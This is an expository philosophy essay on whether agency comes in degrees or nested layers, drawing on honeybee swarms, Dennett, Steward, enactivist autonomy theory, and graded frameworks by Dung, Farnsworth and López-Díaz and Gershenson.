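# Degrees of agency, agents within agents, and the sharing of attention among them

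## What an agent is, and what it means to ask whether agency has degrees or layers

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, and agency is the capacity to do so. Human beings are the standard example. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether bacteria, organs, insect colonies and companies are also agents. They also disagree about whether one thing can have more agency than another, and whether an agent can contain other agents. A swarm of honeybees looking for a home raises all three questions.

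In late spring or early summer, the queen of a strong colony leaves the hive with about half the workers, and they cluster on a nearby branch. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, American Scientist, 2006) describes how the swarm then chooses a new home. The swarm may hold 10,000 bees, but only a few hundred of them, the scouts, fly out to inspect hollow trees. A scout that finds a usable hole returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle and length of her run give the direction and distance of the site, and she dances longer for a better one. Other scouts go to look, and some return to dance for it too. Once enough scouts gather at one site, they go back and press themselves against the resting bees, which warm up their flight muscles, and the whole cluster takes off. Most bees never visit any site and most scouts visit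 only one (*How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*), so hardly any bee can compare the options.

The number of agents hanging from the branch depends partly on what an agent is. Ten thousand is a natural answer, one for each bee. But each bee consists of living cells, and a cell also keeps itself going and controls what crosses its membrane, so the count could be vastly larger. It could also be one, because if the bees do not compare the sites, perhaps the swarm does. Passino, Seeley and Visscher (2008), in *Swarm cognition in honey bees*, list similarities between the organisation of a swarm and that of a vertebrate brain, including parallel processing and a memory spread out in space. The cells, the bees and the swarm could also all be agents together.

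### Action as intentional action

Most philosophical accounts start from a contrast between what someone does and what merely happens. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero (2022) gives the example of being knocked over by a gust of wind and then getting up, where only getting up is something you do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, on what it calls the standard conception, as a being that can act intentionally. This conception goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, and it counts an event as something you did if the event was intentional under at least one description. Suppose you turn on the light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting him is still something you did, because it was the same event as turning on the light, which you did intentionally.

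Under the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions make sense of it and also cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is needed to rule out cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His mental state caused the movement he had in mind, but he did not let go intentionally. The encyclopedia ranks such cases as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory.

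If agency requires beliefs and desires, only creatures that have them can be agents. Davidson thought that only language users do, which would mean that animals without language are not agents. Others attribute beliefs and desires to animals wherever that best explains their behaviour. On a looser reading, the standard theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds that involve no mental representation of a goal. The choice between these views affects whether groups, as well as simple organisms, count as agents. Tomczyk (2025) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that only a wider notion of agency, one that does not start from intention, can show that a system containing human beings is itself an autonomous agent.

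### Individuality, activity and norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the most carefully worked-out version of the wider notion. It sets three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

First, an agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's unity also depended on an observer, that observer would be an agent needing another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces its own parts, including the membrane around them. Unity alone does not make something an agent. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, defines an entity as a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable, and remarks that a soap bubble has this property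 without being an agent.

The individual must also be the source of its activity, a condition that Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They consider two ways of making this exact and reject both. An agent might be whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird supplies very little of it. Or an agent might be whatever has the greater statistical influence on events, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look much the same for nearly the whole descent. Their own proposal is that the agent changes the terms on which it interacts. In slightly simplified notation, let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions that govern how they affect one another:

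dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during some interval T, where p is part of Q

The first two equations treat system and environment alike, in that each changes in a way that depends on both. Only the third treats them differently, because in it the system's own state alters some of the conditions. The diver uses her leg muscles to go from standing on rock to free fall, and after that gravity mostly determines her motion. The interval T allows for the fact that an agent doesn't have to steer all the time.

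The remaining condition is a norm, a standard that the activity can meet or fail to meet. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they are not attempts at anything. The norm must also belong to the system. In the simplest cases, it comes from what the system needs to keep existing. A bacterium that swims away from food is therefore doing badly by its own standard, without a biologist having to supply one.

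Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Interaction | An individual? | Source of the activity? | By its own norm? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
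| Bacterium swimming by chemical cues tied to its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts apply to particular interactions, so this kitten can be an agent without being the agent of its own warming. The formal definition is relative in the same way, since it counts a system as an agent "for a particular coupling" with its environment. Ferrero draws a related distinction between being an agent as a kind of being and playing the agent's role on a given occasion.

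The three conditions share one underlying type of organisation, a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. An agent is such a network that also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help to maintain it. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that the processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, and that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to misread them when it takes the definition to require metabolism. The swarm could therefore still qualify as an agent, provided that its processes sustain one another and that no beekeeper has to decide which of them belong to it.

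### Agency as what makes prediction work

A different approach leaves the internal organisation aside, at least to begin with. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what it was built to do, which is how anyone predicts when an alarm clock will ring. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs. Dennett counts any system as a true believer if this last method yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and holds that there is no further fact about whether it *really* has beliefs.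 Applied to agency, the test is whether treating a system as an agent predicts its behaviour well.

If an agent is anything whose behavior we can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, even a lectern seems to qualify, because it behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett replies that attributing a desire to the lectern gains us nothing, because we already knew it would not move and made up the desire to fit. With people and animals, attributing beliefs and desires yields predictions that no other practical method can supply.

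But what is practical may depend on the observer. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order for 500 shares. He argues that they would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have counted as the same order and had the same effect on the market. He calls his view a mild realism because that pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, although the encyclopedia classes the view as instrumentalism. Whether judgements of agency can be as independent of the observer as this suggests is disputed.

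Dennett also thinks that systems differ by degree, with "no magic moment" on the way from thermostats to people. A thermostat has a handful of belief-like states, and with other attachments the same device could regulate the water in a tank. If it had more senses and could do more things, its states would be harder to reinterpret as being about something else.

The intentional stance works at more than one level for the bees on the branch. If we treat a scout as wanting to recruit others to a good site, we can predict that she will dance longer for a better one. We can also predict where the swarm will go, without following any of the dances, by treating it as wanting a roomy cavity with a small entrance well above the ground. Writing about rival interpretations of the same person, Dennett says that the presence of one such pattern does not rule out another. The same seems to be true of a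 bee and her swarm.

### Four questions that look like one

When people ask whether agency "comes in degrees" or "has levels", they may be asking any of four things.

Asking whether agency is a quantity, something a system can have more or less of, is different from asking whether the word "agent" has borderline cases, where it is unsettled whether the word applies. Ferrero mentions sneezing and laughing at a clown as events that are hard to class as doings or happenings. Such cases don't show that agency is a quantity, just as the unsettled question of whether a hot dog is a sandwich doesn't show that being a sandwich is a matter of degree. There can also be a quantity without borderline cases. Someone might hold that a stone has zero agency, that a thermostat has slightly more, and that any amount above zero makes a system an agent.

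Agency could have several dimensions without being a quantity. In the table above, for example, each interaction gets a yes or no in three respects. Even if the dimensions do come in amounts, they need not add up to a total. A chess program looks many moves ahead but does nothing to keep itself in existence, while a bacterium keeps itself alive without looking far ahead. There may be no answer to which has more agency until somebody decides how to weight foresight against self-maintenance. Ferrero also raises the possibility that the capacities of more complex agents transform those of simpler ones rather than simply adding to them. In that case, human and bacterial agency would not be different amounts of the same thing.

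The last question is whether agents can be nested, one lying wholly inside another, or can overlap, sharing some parts while neither contains the other. This is independent of whether agency comes in degrees. Barandiaran and colleagues treat agency as all-or-nothing, although they allow that the norms behind an action can be stronger or weaker. Yet they expect most natural agents to involve several scales of self-maintaining organisation, metabolic, neural and social, one nested in another, and they allow different organisations to overlap in the same material. So agency can be all-or-nothing and still nested, but their account restricts how. They hold that an agent's regulation of itself must come from the whole, and that a part regulating by a fixed norm of its own, whatever state the whole is in, acts on the agent as an outside constraint. A sub-agent would therefore have to respond to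 the larger agent to be properly part of it. Someone could just as coherently hold the opposite combination, crediting bees, dogs and people with different amounts of agency while denying that any cell or swarm has any.

### Attention and consciousness

Attention is the selection of some information or aims over others for further processing and controlling action. A driver who stops hearing the radio at a busy junction has moved her attention from the radio to the road.

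Attention and agency are both distinct from consciousness. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Ferrero notes that a person who is temporarily unconscious still has the capacity for agency but is not exercising it. The standard theory requires an agent to have beliefs and desires, but not to deliberate about them consciously. The case for calling a bacterium an agent rests on its organisation and behaviour, not on whether it feels anything. Conversely, a person who could not act at all might still be in pain. Counting the agents on the branch therefore does not tell us how many minds there can suffer or enjoy anything.

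The main positions on degrees and layers of agency are these:

- Agency is all-or-nothing, and apparent differences of degree are differences in something else, such as skill.
- Agency comes in degrees, from very simple systems up to human beings.
- Any degree of agency is relative to a frame, meaning the observer's prior choices about where the system ends and what counts as a goal.
- Living things are agents made of agents, from the cell upwards.
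- The way a system shares out attention among its parts shows how many agents it contains.
- Layered agents are surplus to requirements, because an account at one level already explains everything that the extra agents were meant to explain.

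## The view that agency is all-or-nothing

On the all-or-nothing view, a honeybee either is an agent or is not, and if she is, she is as much an agent as the beekeeper. The beekeeper can do far more, such as plan for next year and explain her plans to other people. But holders of the view think being an agent is like being a parent, in that someone with five children is no more a parent than someone with one. One argument for the view appeals to definitions with several parts, another to the power to act or refrain, and a third to the way living things produce themselves.

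### Meeting every condition at once

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to be an individual, to be the source of its activity and to act by a norm of its own. The philosopher Helen Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, gives a different list. As she describes our ordinary concept, an agent:

- can move some or all of something that we think of as its body;
- has some form of subjective point of view;
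- has at least simple mental states, such as wanting, trying or perceiving;
- settles certain matters about how its body moves, so that nothing beforehand made those movements necessary.

If every condition for agency is necessary, a system that lacks one of them is not an agent to any degree. A woman who has never married, for example, meets one condition for being a bachelor, but that doesn't make her partly a bachelor. Likewise, the tremors of Parkinson's disease meet two of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency, but we wouldn't call them partial actions.

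This is a good argument against counting the conditions a system meets and calling the total its degree of agency. It doesn't rule out degrees, because a system may be able to meet each condition to a greater or lesser extent. Suppose we scored each of Steward's four conditions from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores. A system with 0.9 on three conditions and 0 on the other would get 0, as it should if every condition is necessary. But a system with 0.5 on all four would get about 0.06, and one with 0.9 on all four would get about 0.66. Agency would then come in degrees even though every condition was necessary. To block this, defenders of the all-or-nothing view need conditions that can't be partly met, or a reason to ignore the differences between systems that meet them all.

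### Settling what happens

Settling is the best candidate on Steward's list for a condition that cannot be partly met. An agent settles a matter, in her sense, when its action resolves a question that was open until then. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, she explains the idea with a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because under the right conditions it must dissolve. A person has a two-way power to raise her arm, because she could also refrain in exactly the same conditions. For Steward, only things with two-way powers are agents.

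This puts agency in conflict with determinism, the thesis that all the facts at one time, together with the laws of nature, entail everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, the distant past settled every animal's movements before the animal made them. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, concludes that a deterministic world would contain no agents. She adds that she would have to withdraw the claim if physics showed our world to be deterministic.

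Steward accepts that a bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable, by instinct, to refrain from stalking it, so she states her requirement more carefully. For an agent's doing φ to count as an action, it must also be describable as doing some V that the agent was able not to do. The cat could have taken another route or waited longer before pouncing. Similarly, a parent whose children are in a burning house may be unable to refrain from running in, but can still choose between the front door and the back.

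Settling seems to be all-or-nothing because, for each detail of a movement, the past either determined it or left it open. Steward's magazine essay contrasts a dog, which can decide whether to urinate or chase a stick, with a spider, which probably has far fewer options. But if the spider settles only where to build its web, it still settles that completely. Animals can therefore differ in how much they settle without any of them being only partly a settler.

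The argument depends on a strict reading of "able to refrain". Many philosophers hold that someone is able to refrain if she would have refrained had she wanted to, which can be true even in a deterministic world. On their reading, ability plausibly comes in degrees, since some people would need a much stronger wish to refrain than others. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, argues that Steward needs a stronger case that agency and determinism are incompatible.

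Settling a matter also requires more than openness. On the usual interpretation of quantum physics, nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays, but the atom doesn't settle the matter. Steward answers that when an animal acts, the whole animal affects its parts in a way that does not reduce to some parts affecting others. She argues that when she types a paragraph, her fingers, balance, eyesight and command of English all have to work together, and that citing the earlier states of those parts only explains one giant coincidence by another. A critic could reply that learning and natural selection explain this coordination well enough. Even if Steward is right, animals can be more or less coordinated, so agency may still come in degrees.

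Among animals, Steward draws the line for agency somewhere between sponges and earthworms. She also excludes the paramecium, a single-celled creature. In 2009 she wrote that a few simple equations govern its movement, which leaves nothing for it to settle. Steward (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Animal Agency*, is more cautious. She cites research from 1924 and 1930 on the effects of temperature and acidity, and says only that it would not surprise her if a manageable number of such factors predicted nearly everything a paramecium does.

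Her favourite case on the other side is Portia, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. In the Australian rainforest, Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one fail to lure its prey out of a web. It disappeared for about an hour, reappeared on a rock high above, then let itself down on a thread and ate the other spider. Steward thinks the goal is instinctive but that Portia itself chooses the means. *A Metaphysics for Freedom #3* (2020), a blogger's summary of a chapter of her book, reports that she includes earthworms because Darwin found their ways of carrying out tasks too variable to be strictly instinctive. A review in Philosophy Now says she also allows that insects can settle matters.

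So her answer for the swarm on the branch is probably ten thousand agents, one for each bee. The bees' cells seem no more likely to be agents than a paramecium, and in 2012 she doubted whether the idea of an agent that is not an animal even makes sense, which excludes the swarm itself. But variable behaviour is weak evidence of settling, because a complicated enough mechanism would be just as hard to predict. Nobody can tell by watching Portia whether the past had left her route open.

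As further evidence that the divide is real, Steward notes that people start to draw it in infancy. She cites an experiment by Spelke, Phillips and Woodward in which seven-month-olds watched one object approach another. The infants looked longer when the second object moved off without contact than when the two touched, which suggests surprise, but they showed no such effect when people replaced the objects. In an experiment by Gergely and colleagues, twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight across, as though they expected it to take the efficient route to a goal.

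Steward assumes by default that dividing things into agents and non-agents is useful because it reflects a real difference. But the twelve-month-olds applied this division to circles on a screen, and she grants that an animal gives a weaker impression of agency when it has no visible face. Infants may be simplifying a continuum when they sort the world into two groups.

### Networks that produce themselves

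The enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies, sets a much lower threshold for agency. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace its idea of autonomy to the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, developed by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. The model is again the living cell. Its network of processes is closed, meaning that each process depends on another in the network and supports another. Barandiaran and colleagues also require this.

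A network either has closure or lacks it. If a cell stops making membrane, the remaining reactions may continue for a while, but they eventually stop because nothing replaces what they lose. A loop missing one of its ten links is not closed at all. So if agency requires closure, a system that is nearly closed has no agency yet.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that closure is not enough because its only standard is whether the network carries on or breaks up. That standard cannot explain why one of two situations a bacterium can survive is worse for it than the other. He adds adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself according to whether it is approaching or moving away from the limits of what it can survive. A cell that starts pumping out salt before the concentration becomes deadly is adaptive, whereas one whose membrane happens to withstand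 salty water is merely robust. For Di Paolo, an agent also regulates its interactions with its surroundings, for instance by swimming away from the salt.

Di Paolo treats adaptivity as a property with many layers. It also involves degrees, because a system has to respond to how near it is to danger, and some organisms have more ways of responding than others. But he defines a system as adaptive if it regulates itself this way in at least some circumstances, and whether it does seems to be a yes-or-no question. Adaptivity can therefore make an organism's situation better or worse without making the organism more or less of an agent. Still, it allows for variation that closure did not. Di Paolo and Thompson describe later developments in this tradition as extensions of the original theory, perhaps even departures from it.

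Closure is also less clear-cut than it sounds. If stopping one process slows another by a tenth, somebody has to decide whether the second depends on the first. Similarly, some bacteria that live inside other cells have lost the genes for making substances they need and take those substances from the host. Somebody has to decide how much such a bacterium can lose before its network no longer counts as closed.

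Barandiaran and colleagues count a swimming bacterium as an agent, while Steward excludes the paramecium, a much larger and more complicated cell. Neither side thinks that single cells have a small amount of agency, so they can't compromise on an intermediate degree. Each needs a reason to think that its own condition for agency is the one that matters.

### Crossing the line gradually

Any sharp line between agents and non-agents seems hard to place in evolution or childhood, because both proceed by small steps. Animals that settle things descend from single cells that, on Steward's account, settle nothing. No parent in that line of descent differed much from its offspring, so it seems arbitrary to call the offspring an agent and the parent not. Children raise the same problem for any account that requires wanting or trying. A two-year-old wants things and tries to do them, while a fertilised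 egg does neither, and there seems to be no single day on which this changes. The self-production argument avoids the problem with children, because a fertilised egg is already a self-producing cell, but it faces the same problem at the origin of life.

A defender can reply that gradual change sometimes has a sudden result. People forming a ring may shuffle towards each other for a long time, but the ring closes only when the last two hands meet. Similarly, a set of chemical reactions could have become self-producing when one more reaction joined the rest. This reply preserves the argument from closure, at least once we have fixed which dependences count, but it means that a tiny difference decides whether a network is an agent. A network just short of closure and one that had just achieved it might have behaved almost identically for some time, and knowing that only one was an agent would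 hardly have helped anyone predict what they did next.

The reply is less effective for settling. Even if there was a first animal that could have moved otherwise than it did, chance may already have affected the movements of single cells. If so, openness came before agency, and animals' control over their own parts still had to evolve, probably gradually. Steward herself suggests that action increasingly dominates behaviour as organisms become more complex. She could still hold that each movement either is an action or is not, and that actions make up a larger share of the movements of more complex animals.

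She does not insist on a sharp line. In a note to the 2009 paper, she says that red and pink are distinct even though some shades are not clearly either. The example is awkward for the all-or-nothing view, since pink paint is red paint with more white in it. In her 2012 paper, she suggests that people and the higher animals may be better described as being at the same end of a spectrum than on the same side of a divide. Allowing borderline cases means giving up the claim that everything either is an agent or is not, though it doesn't turn agency into a quantity.

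Steward's discussion of rationality suggests another answer to the problem of children. She takes from the philosopher Matthew Boyle a reading of Aristotle on which calling human beings rational describes what they are like when they develop as they should, so a baby belongs to a rational kind before it can reason. Someone could say the same about agency. But then an embryo would count as an agent before it could do anything, and the argument doesn't help with evolution, in which the kinds themselves change.

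A more general reply accepts that the underlying capacities vary but denies that agency varies with them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls calls being inside a circle a range property, because points can lie at different distances from the centre and still be equally inside the circle. He used the idea to explain how people with different moral capacities can have an equal claim to justice, provided they reach a minimum.

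This idea saves the argument from joint conditions. One animal may perceive more sharply than another or pursue its aims more flexibly, but they are equally agents if each does both well enough. The multiplied scores would then measure the capacities behind agency rather than agency itself. The idea also fits Steward's dog and spider, which both settle something even though they have different numbers of options.

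Anyone who holds this view has to justify where the threshold lies. The definition of a circle fixes its edge, and Rawls had a moral reason to ignore differences above the minimum, because he wanted a basis for treating people equally. Someone trying to explain what animals do has no such reason. Knowing how well an animal perceives and how flexibly it responds is usually more informative than knowing that it has passed some threshold. The threshold is easier to justify if the criterion is settling, because there is an obvious difference between settling nothing and settling something. But a defender of degrees can accept that threshold and then ask how far past it each animal is.

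## The view that agency comes in degrees

On the graded view, a sponge larva, a cat and an adult human can all be agents, but to different degrees. The larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a coral reef to anchor itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason to deny that it is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind. A grain of sand might take the same path across the reef, but only because the current carried it.

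Agency, which the larva has and the sand lacks, seems to come in degrees, as we would expect if it evolved gradually. The larva pursues a few goals in a few ways. A cat pursues more goals and picks up new ones during its life, and a person can also save for retirement. If we know only that all three are agents, we can't predict which of them will respond to a failure today by trying something different tomorrow.

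Dung (2025) argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that agency can explain more if it comes in degrees. If agency has no degrees and nearly every animal has it, it can't explain how one animal differs from another. If only humans have it, it might explain how humans differ from everything else, but not how a cat differs from a larva. The argument isn't decisive, because someone who thinks agency is all-or-nothing can describe the same capacities under other names.

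### Dung's five dimensions

Dung describes agency by five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system's scores on all five make up its agency profile.

A system is goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many different situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung uses Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal helps us predict what the system does. A bacterium passes because it reliably avoids harmful chemicals, while a pocket calculator fails because there is no state it keeps seeking out. A system with a higher level of agency represents how good various outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, and then works out what to do. A system that acts from habit has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists can tell the two apart by training a rat to press a lever for food and then, away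 from the lever, making the food unappealing. If the rat goes on pressing as before, it was probably acting from habit.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system functions without anyone deliberately intervening. A television does nothing until somebody turns it on, whereas animals start moving by themselves. More autonomous systems also rely more on what they have learned and less on what evolution or a designer built into them. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous because they develop new preferences during their lives and their behavior is not stereotyped.

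Efficacy is the ability to affect the world through goal-directed behaviour without relying on someone else. A system that only gives advice has none, because a person has to act on the advice. A system that acts under human supervision has a little, and one that changes the physical world without help has a lot.

A system's score for planning depends on how far ahead it can look and whether it can make decisions that build on one another. To score at all, it must have learned to value some outcomes for what they lead to. Dung's animal example is the scrub jay, which hides food for later.

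Dung uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to do so. Humans meet this condition, and some intelligent animals may too.

These definitions give roughly the following profiles for a bacterium, a chess program that taught itself by playing against itself, and an adult human.

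| Dimension | Bacterium | Self-taught chess program | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | High, if it compares the expected results of its moves | High |
| Autonomy | Low: moves unprompted but learns little | Doubtful: learns for itself but waits for someone to start a game | High |
| Efficacy | High: acts on its surroundings unaided | Low: changes only a virtual board | High |
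| Planning | None | Considerable, but only in chess | High |
| Intentionality | None | None | High |

The program would score lower if programmers had written all its chess knowledge by hand. Dung gives credit for planning only where some of it is learned, so such a program might score nothing for planning even if it searched twenty moves ahead. This is odd, because the planning dimension depends on how far ahead a system can plan.

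Dung also treats minimal goal-directedness as a precondition for scoring on any of the other dimensions. A robot that chose its movements at random could act by itself and affect its surroundings, but Dung would not call it an agent because it would not be pursuing anything. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise separates whether a system is an agent from how much agency it has. It lists five elements that every agent must have at least in part, including standing aims and the ability to revise behaviour after feedback.

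### What "more" means when there are several dimensions

According to Dung, one system has more agency than another exactly when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this standard, the human in the table has more agency than both the bacterium and the chess program. The bacterium scores higher than the program on efficacy but lower on planning, so neither has more agency than the other.

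Suppose system A scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for planning, while system B scores 2 and 4. Neither has more agency than the other, but they are not tied in the ordinary sense. If they were, even a small improvement in A would put it ahead. Raising A's autonomy to 5 would give A more agency than it had before, but not more than B, because B would still be ahead on planning.

We can force a ranking by weighting the dimensions:

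total = (weight of autonomy × autonomy score) + (weight of planning × planning score)

With equal weights of 1, A and B both score 6. If autonomy counts double, A scores higher, 10 to 8, and if planning counts double, B scores higher by the same margin. The two profiles don't determine which weights to use.

Adding up the scores also assumes that they are more than ranks. If a 4 for autonomy only means "the fourth step up", we could just as well label that step 10. A would then lead by 12 to 6, even with equal weights and no change in either system. Dung's rule avoids this problem because relabelling the steps in the same order never changes which system is ahead on a dimension.

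The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked, rather than a single scale. It ranks more pairs when the dimensions are more positively correlated. If the five scores were independent and there were no ties, one of two randomly chosen systems would score higher on all five only one time in sixteen. Real capacities are probably more correlated than that. Dung, for example, expects long-range planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence.

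The ordering also depends on which dimensions are included, and nobody has settled that. Chai and Railton list seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality to describe AI agents. If A beats B on all of Dung's dimensions, adding a dimension on which B beats A makes them incomparable.

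The same change could count as more agency on one list and less on another. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Preference rigidity means keeping the same preferences and decision patterns from one task to the next. A cat that keeps acquiring new tastes would gain autonomy on Dung's definition but might lose preference rigidity.

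Some writers do put agency on a single scale. *Extended Creativity* (2025) adopts a continuum from the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. Its lowest level is the capacity to produce effects, and its higher levels include responding to context and choosing among alternatives. But the current that carries the grain of sand produces effects, so it would have some agency too. A single scale is more convincing if it measures something that the current lacks altogether.

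### Counting levels of control

In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) asks whether agency is binary or progressive, and proposes a scale that counts the nested levels of control an organism exercises over itself. He calls the number of levels will-nestedness, or N.

A system has N = 0 if outside events entirely determine what it does, or if its stability is just a balance of forces. A star, for example, keeps its shape because pressure balances gravity, and it contains no target size. A cell that regulates its water content has N = 1 because its own structure contains the level it works to maintain. *E. coli* bacteria also have N = 1, because they inherit the rules by which they steer and cannot rewrite them.

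At N = 2, the organism also controls something about that control. It might learn a better target for itself or choose between competing actions. Farnsworth's example of choosing is *Stentor*, a single-celled creature that anchors itself while it feeds. If something harmful keeps disturbing it, it detaches and searches for a new site while ignoring stimuli it would normally respond to. Higher values of N require additional features, such as memory and an internal model of oneself, but he sees no limit in principle.

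N ranks all organisms in a single order but does not measure the size of the differences between them, so an organism with N = 2 does not have twice as much agency as one with N = 1. The levels are levels of control within one agent, not separate agents inside it, because Farnsworth attributes an organism's will to the whole organism.

The scale is less useful for comparing more complex animals. Farnsworth suggests that the structures that select actions in insect and vertebrate brains both provide N of at least 2, but he gives no exact figure for a fly, a cat or a person. It also isn't always clear what to count. He says that an organism reaches N = 2 if it created the information that guides its actions, but he also treats choosing between actions as the central example of N above 1. *Stentor* might choose using an inherited switch, and would then pass only the second test. Until we know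 which test matters, we can't say whether *Stentor* ranks above *E. coli*.

### Conditions that come apart

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, deny that agency belongs on a single scale at all. They distinguish four conditions that a living system can meet:

- Autonomy: the system produces itself, as a living cell does, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- Goal-directedness: its organisation steers it towards states in which it can survive.
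- Agency: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, using an anticipatory organisation that it produces and maintains itself.
- Open-endedness: it can change what its options are, for instance by developing new senses or new ways of acting.

To see how simpler systems relate to more complex ones, López-Díaz and Gershenson start with a diagram of a cell that builds itself, senses and responds, then delete relations until only an elementary chemical reaction is left. One diagram ranks at or below another if the other contains all of its relations. Partway down, they split a diagram in two. In one half, earlier products affect later reactions, which gives the system a kind of memory, but the system does not produce everything that drives it. In the other, two processes maintain each other. Each half has relations that the other lacks, so neither ranks higher.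 They call this sort of incomparability "a substantive result, not a defect of the taxonomy".

Farnsworth presents his levels as stages in evolution, but they insist that the order of their conditions is not an evolutionary sequence. A lineage could skip a condition, lose one, or rely on another organism to supply it. A virus, for example, can reproduce and evolve, but it depends on its host to regenerate the structures it needs. A machine can pursue a goal without maintaining itself. Counting levels of control would not show these differences.

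The two accounts also disagree about where agency starts. Farnsworth gives every living thing an N of at least 1, and he counts bacteria as autonomous agents even though they inherit all their guiding information. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that a system can maintain itself and steer towards survival without being an agent. The chess program would not qualify on their account either, even though it looks ahead, because people decided what information it receives, which moves it can make and what counts as winning. They allow that an artificial system could be an agent if it generated its own organisation and norms as living things do.

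López-Díaz and Gershenson present their theory as an alternative to all-or-nothing judgements, but much of what it grades is the organisation that leads up to agency. They say that systems below the threshold have precursors of agency rather than small amounts of it, which someone who thinks agency is all-or-nothing could accept. The theory is more clearly graded above the threshold, where stronger agents can revise more of what they sense and control. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose numerical indices for some of these differences.

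### Skill, power and agency

Perhaps cats and people are equally agents, and people are just better at it or can get more done. Similarly, someone who can barely cross the pool is a weak swimmer, but she is still a swimmer, and an Olympic champion is not more of one. The philosopher Heering argues that when we spill the water we are trying to pour, we are still exercising our ability to pour, only badly. If so, doing something badly need not mean having less of the ability, let alone being less of an agent.

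Of Dung's dimensions, efficacy is the most vulnerable to this objection. People with locked-in syndrome cannot move, except to communicate with their eyes. Dung says they are agents who score high on everything else, but whose agency is diminished because they lack efficacy. It seems more natural to say that they have lost power rather than agency. They still want things and make decisions, and when a carer carries out a decision for them, the decision is still theirs. A general also gets most things done through other people, but giving an order is no less an action than digging a trench.

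In *Agency and Disability*, Timpe (2018) points out that a disability can affect whether someone has a capacity involved in agency or whether she can exercise it. Locked-in syndrome leaves a person able to form and revise plans but takes away most ways of carrying them out. An illness that left someone able to move but unable to adjust her plans to new circumstances would damage her agency more.

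The best reply to the objection is therefore to give up efficacy and defend the dimensions closer to what makes something an agent. The larva, unlike the sand, is an agent because it adjusts what it does to reach certain states. A cat can adjust to more kinds of obstacles and has more ways of getting around them, so it has more of what makes the larva an agent. Stronger muscles would make the cat more powerful but wouldn't improve its ability to adjust.

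A critic could answer that the champion also has more of the ability that makes someone a swimmer, the ability to move through water by her own efforts, yet we don't call her more of a swimmer. But this may only reflect how we use the noun. We do say that a child who manages a few strokes before sinking can swim a little, and the champion's greater ability is real whatever we call it. If "agent" works like "swimmer", agency is a range property, like being inside a circle, and all agents have it equally even though the capacities behind it vary.

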